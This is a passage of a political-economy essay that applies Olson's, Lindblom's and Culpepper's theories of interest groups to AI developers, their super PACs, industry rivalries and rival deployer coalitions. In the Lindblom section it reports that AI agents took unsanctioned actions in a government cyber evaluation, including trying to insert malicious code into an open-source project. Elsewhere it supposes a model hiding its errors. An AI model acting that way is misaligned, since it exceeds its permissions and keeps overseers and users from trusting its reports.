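In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson applied the argument to whole countries. Groups are hard and slow to organise, so they accumulate wherever war or revolution doesn't destroy them. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) summarises the claim: "The longer the country is stable, the more distributional coalitions they're going to have." A distributional coalition is a group that tries to get a larger share of existing income rather than produce more. Econlib gives the example of steelmakers who win limits on imports. The limits raise prices for steel buyers and encourage other industries to seek the same protection. Such coalitions decide slowly because their members must bargain with each other, and they tend to resist technology that would upset their agreements.

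Olson thought Germany and Japan grew faster than Britain after 1945 partly because dictatorship and defeat had destroyed many of their interest groups. Countries rebuilding after wartime destruction can also grow quickly for a while, which weakens the comparison as evidence.

The harm a coalition is willing to cause depends on how much of society it covers. A group whose members earn 1 per cent of the national income bears about 1 per cent of any general loss, so it profits from a favourable rule unless the rule costs society more than 100 times what the group gains. For a group with a third of the national income, the limit is three times. Olson called such broad organisations "encompassing". His examples included Sweden's union confederation, which had so many members that they would have borne much of the loss from any policy that made the country poorer.

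Olson did not think bargaining among groups would correct the problem. According to Thingfinder (2014), a personal blog, the first of the book's nine implications is that no country will have all its common interests organised equally. This contradicts Charles Lindblom's hope, expressed in the 1960s, that most important interests would have somebody watching over them.

### Where the developers fit

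AI developers are close to Olson's small group. Seven companies make nearly all of America's frontier models, and three of them could draw up plans for a Standards Authority within a few months. Their stakes are large enough for individuals to fund campaigns. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman were among a few technology leaders who put $50 million into Leading the Future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The people a badly tested model might harm are spread across the whole population, and few know in advance that they will be affected.

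The developers are also narrow in Olson's sense. A developer with income of $100 billion in a $30 trillion economy would bear only about 1/300 of a loss spread across the economy. Even a consortium that included every developer would encompass only a small part of society.

This arithmetic probably understates developers' caution about the worst accidents. A developer whose model caused a disaster could lose its whole business, and its executives would be among the dead in a catastrophe that killed everyone. But an executive who expects a competitor to build the same model anyway may think that holding back would only lose the company customers. The comparison with a farm lobby therefore fits best for ordinary problems, such as fraud or a hospital's computer failure, where most of the harm falls on other people.

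### Divisions among the companies

A typical national interest group wants roughly one thing from government, whereas AI companies are spending money against each other. OpenAI wants regulation only at the federal level, while Anthropic supports stricter rules and state efforts in places such as New York and California (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). The two companies also compete for investors, staff and customers (WYSU, 2026), so their political dispute is partly a business rivalry.

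The dispute produced two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The figures for spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the figure for Anthropic's share of the money comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

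| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state ones | Stricter oversight |
| Main known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm; Brockman and his wife | Anthropic, which gave half of $80 million |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
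| Primary of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores's defeat is also poor evidence that money decided the race, since his side spent nearly twice as much as the other. Some winners did not adopt their donors' positions. Leading the Future's committee spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

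Companies are also divided internally. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the political groups, but OpenAI's employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state contests through its own committees. Nvidia had no political committee, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, thanked Trump for "seeing through" the warnings about AI, according to Taha in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*. Cohere, whose chief executive made the cartel accusation, distrusts the joint effort for different reasons.

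A defender of the comparison could answer that other lobbies are divided too, since sugar growers want high sugar prices and sweet makers want low ones. The AI companies may also agree on what matters most to them. Just Security found that when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI action plan in 2025, Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, all wanted federal law to override differing state laws. Anthropic, which supports state laws, is the main exception among the large developers.

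Divided companies can also compromise. The White House discussed its draft rules for testing new models with staff from Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Jamie Dimon Reportedly Wants Banks, Tech Giants, Utilities, And Other Sectors*. The Wall Street Journal expected the framework to exempt American open-weight models from testing. That would suit Nvidia and Meta, which publish such models, while the developers of closed models would keep a testing programme they could leave. The final text is secret, so outsiders can't check whether the companies struck this bargain.

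Opposing campaigns do not cancel each other out when one aims to prevent a law. Opponents can stop a federal bill at any stage, so the supporters of audits whom Anthropic's $40 million may help to elect have to win at every one.

### Many legislatures

Olson's coalitions grow in countries with stable borders, where a group can win over one legislature and then defend what it has won. He thought opening borders weakened them, because companies that had colluded on prices at home had to start again once foreign producers could sell there. AI developers sell almost everywhere and have always had to satisfy more than one government. An agreement with Congress would not exempt them from the EU's AI Act or Australia's planned law.

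Companies also have different allies in different countries. In July 2026 the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea launched a council to advise on AI policy and regulation, with members including OpenAI, Cohere and JPMorgan Chase, according to The Korea Times' *AMCHAM launches AI Leadership Council to bolster Korea-US AI cooperation* (2026). Two months later, Cohere's chief executive was attacking the largest American developers. In November JPMorgan helped found a group in the United States that complained of being left out of AI policy. Foreign companies in Seoul share an interest in a friendly Korean government even if they disagree about who should write the rules in America.

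But a few large companies can afford a lobbyist in every capital, while citizens have to organise again in each country. Having many legislatures makes it harder for developers to get a final settlement, though it may burden their opponents even more.

### The privileged position of business

Lindblom had trusted bargaining among groups in the 1960s, but in *Politics and Markets* (1977) he concluded that business was different from other interests. In a market economy, companies decide where people work, what factories make and how fast the economy grows. A government can forbid companies to do things, but it can't order them to invest, so it has to offer incentives. Elected officials know that a recession could end their careers, so they pay attention to what companies need even if no lobbyist visits them. Lindblom called this the "privileged position of business".

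He developed the point in "The Market as Prison" (1982), arguing that markets punish reforms automatically. If a new rule makes investment less profitable, companies invest less and people lose jobs, even if nobody meant to frighten the government. Officials learn to expect this and drop some reforms before proposing them. U.S. Steel's silence in Gary fits this account better than Olson's, since the company apparently did not need to campaign.

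AI developers have this kind of power over a president who sees their industry as an engine of the stock market. The government also needs their help to regulate them, which gives them an advantage that most of the companies Lindblom described lacked. Asianet Newsable reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in a cyber evaluation, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Among other things, the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off, which outsiders usually can't do with a closed model unless its developer gives them special access.

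Politicians who want stricter rules have a similar need for information. House Democrats set up a commission on AI in December 2025 to "develop policy expertise in partnership" with AI companies and others, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). One of its leaders, Representative Valerie Foushee, won her 2026 primary with help from Public First. NDTV Profit reports that after the election she promised to demand federal transparency, accountability and technical standards. Any of these could leave developers in control of releases.

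Lindblom's theory can explain too much if it attributes every weak law to business privilege. American companies had the same control over investment in the early 1970s, when Congress passed strict laws on air, water and workplace safety despite strong industry opposition. California is a similar exception today. A government can depend less on AI companies by hiring specialists and buying computing power, but its testers would still need access to the closed models.

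### Customers and strategic assets

Governments also buy what developers sell. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A department that relies on a model has a reason to object if another part of the government wants to withdraw it. Developers also help the government defend the country against dangers that their own products increase. In the Gold Eagle initiative, which the administration started in July 2026, they share information with infrastructure companies and federal agencies about software weaknesses that AI has found, according to CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*.

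European governments treat their industry as an asset too. On 2 December President Emmanuel Macron announced that the French developer Mistral and seven industrial groups, including Airbus, ASML and Siemens, would collaborate on AI projects. The French presidency estimated that the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy in the early 2030s, according to Enikos.gr's *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς για την ανάπτυξη* (2026), a Greek news report. Macron said Europe did not want only to consume other people's innovations. A government that has announced such plans may be reluctant to restrict the only European developer close to the frontier, even if Mistral never asks for leniency.

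Strategic importance to the government does not put AI developers entirely outside the study of interest groups, since arms manufacturers have long been in the same position. It can also work against a company, because a government may place tighter controls on an asset it values, as the temporary ban on exporting Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models shows. A customer as large as the Defense Department could also require independent testing in its contracts without waiting for Congress, though only developers that want the contracts would have to comply.

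### Bargaining while the technology changes

Accommodation works best when each group knows what it has and can keep it. A dairy farmers' association can defend a price support for decades because milk changes very little. The AI industry changes so fast that a bargain over particular benchmarks could be obsolete before anyone signed it. The three companies that were planning a Standards Authority in July had still not announced its launch in December, and several new models had come out in the meantime.

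Political positions have changed almost as fast. Leading the Future set out to make politicians afraid to oppose the industry. Fourteen months after its launch, it had sharply cut its spending in contested races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Olson's coalitions usually resist new technology to protect what they already have, whereas AI developers profit from introducing it.

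This is a good reason to doubt that the companies can preserve their market shares or a fixed set of tests. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they can keep their right to decide on releases, because that right can stay the same while every model changes. If a consortium takes a year to agree on a test and Congress takes longer to pass a law, developers keep deciding on releases by default. The slow bargaining that Olson described would then protect them even if the consortium accomplished nothing.

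### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued instead that business tends to win when voters care little about an issue. His *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, and managers usually got what they wanted. The managers knew more than politicians and journalists, who tended to defer to them, and they often worked through informal committees that business people dominated. On executive pay, which angered voters, politicians had a reason to learn about the subject and overrule the managers. Companies' money and expertise give them less influence once politicians could lose an election over an issue.

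Leading the Future's strategy suggests it understood this. Its advertisements were to discuss subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if they never mentioned AI, the Los Angeles Times reported in February. An advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, mentioned only "American technology investment" in the race against China, according to Gold. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's fund, had used the same approach in 2024.

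By the autumn AI was no longer a quiet issue. According to HR NEWS's summary of an analysis by The Intercept, the two largest AI networks had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats won several races by campaigning against data centres. Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". Leading the Future and a closely linked committee had spent more than $4 million trying to save Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

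These events are consistent with Culpepper's account, but they don't establish it. The national swing towards Democrats would have defeated some of the industry's candidates anyway. HR NEWS also reports that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes, which is hard to reconcile with the exit polls taken days later. Public First reduced its general-election spending too, although publicity should have helped its side. Both networks may have preferred primaries because fewer people vote in them and a given sum has more effect.

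AI can also be a prominent issue while the details of its regulation get little public attention. A voter who opposes a data centre may never ask who chooses an auditor or what counts as failing a test. The administration kept its testing framework secret while politicians were competing to sound tough on technology companies. On Culpepper's account, public anger should therefore make Congress more likely to pass legislation, while companies keep much of their influence over the definitions and technical schedules. Release approval may be an exception, because voters can easily understand it and it would be difficult to hide in a schedule.

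Prominence can also fade. Members of the new Congress may be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money, as Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, told reporters after the election. Whether they stay frightened until a bill reaches its last committee probably depends on what AI systems do in the meantime.

### Whether rival groups form

Truman and other pluralists expected people disturbed by a change to organise against it. Seven companies that use AI did so on 19 November, when they launched America's AI Deployer Council. Its members are FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. Their open letter said that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*).

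If a model that an airline uses to schedule maintenance starts hiding its errors, the developer may have to tell a regulator. But John Bailey, an adviser to the council, said the developer does not have to tell the business using the model, even though that business is still responsible for managing the risk. He also worried that suddenly shutting down a model for safety reasons could create new dangers for companies that had built it into critical systems.

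The complaint about being left out is only partly fair. NIST (2024) listed Pfizer as a member of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, and PYMNTS's *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government's Consortium on Safety* named JPMorgan. Both companies were invited to the discussion, though membership in a body of more than 200 organisations may not have given either much influence.

Other businesses had organised earlier. In June 2025 eight companies, including Salesforce, Atlassian and Docusign, formed the AI Integrators Council to represent firms that build AI into their own products (Axios, 2025). They asked the White House to recognise them as a separate part of the industry, according to ExecutiveBiz's *8 Companies Launch AI Integrators Council to Guide AI Policy* (2025). In July 2026 Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan began recruiting for a larger group on AI risks, and CNA's sources said the effort had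 reached more than 40 companies in banking, energy, water, transport and other industries.

A pluralist can count this as a success, since groups with different interests formed within about 18 months. Olson would point out that their members are mostly large companies with money and lobbyists, which his theory predicts will organise. Dimon's group is still somewhat closer to an encompassing organisation than a consortium of developers is, because banks, railways and water companies would bear the losses from many failures that a developer could ignore, and so have a strong interest in learning about them.

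The deployers could strengthen the case for disclosure but weaken the case for structural reform. They want more information about incidents, but a company that depends on a model has reason to fear a regulator that can withdraw it overnight. Bailey described a practical danger and did not oppose every shutdown power. A law could address that danger by requiring notice where possible and a backup system for critical uses. If Congress instead removed the shutdown power, the arrival of a rival group would have helped developers keep control of releases.

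Organisations outside business have also multiplied. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute is pressing for compulsory audits. Demand Progress, a progressive group, built a website tracking which candidates benefit from Leading the Future's money, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*. The website makes it easier for voters to get informed, and the effort that takes is one of the things that usually keep a large group from acting.

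Groups of this kind seldom rely on small donations from the people they represent. Jack Walker found in his 1983 survey of American interest groups that most citizen groups had started with money from patrons such as foundations and wealthy individuals. Public First fits that pattern, but its largest patron is Anthropic, an AI developer. Anthropic may fund the campaign for stricter rules because its leaders believe in them, and the money has helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI laws. But if Anthropic withdrew its support, the campaign would lose half of its largest fund, and the people who would benefit from stricter rules could do little about it.

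### Who has no organisation

Workers have unions, but most Americans don't belong to one, and unions have little reason to spend members' dues on people who have never been hired. The Council for Inclusive Capitalism (2026) announced in November that it would bring together business, investor and policy leaders to discuss how AI could benefit workers. It refers repeatedly to employers and investors in its plans but doesn't name a union, though it worked with labour partners on an earlier energy project. Employers who want to treat their staff well can still disagree with them about how many staff they need.

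Small businesses and local hospitals use the same models as JPMorgan but can't afford a policy team. They would benefit if the Deployer Council won a rule requiring developers to report incidents to every customer, but would get nothing if developers privately agreed to warn only their largest clients. The volunteers who maintain open-source software are in a worse position, because an AI agent can attack their projects even if they have never bought a model.

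Almost everyone shares an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but Olson's theory predicts that people will organise least around it. The interest is spread over the whole population, people benefit whether or not they contribute, and a group that succeeds has nothing to show its donors. Elections partly make up for this, since voting takes little effort and voters can put pressure on politicians without a lobbyist. But voters can't easily use an election to express an opinion on a testing threshold. Most of the people an American model could harm also live outside the United States and can't vote there. Australians at least have a government that plans to regulate developers itself. A country with a smaller market has less leverage over developers, because they could stop selling there rather than comply.
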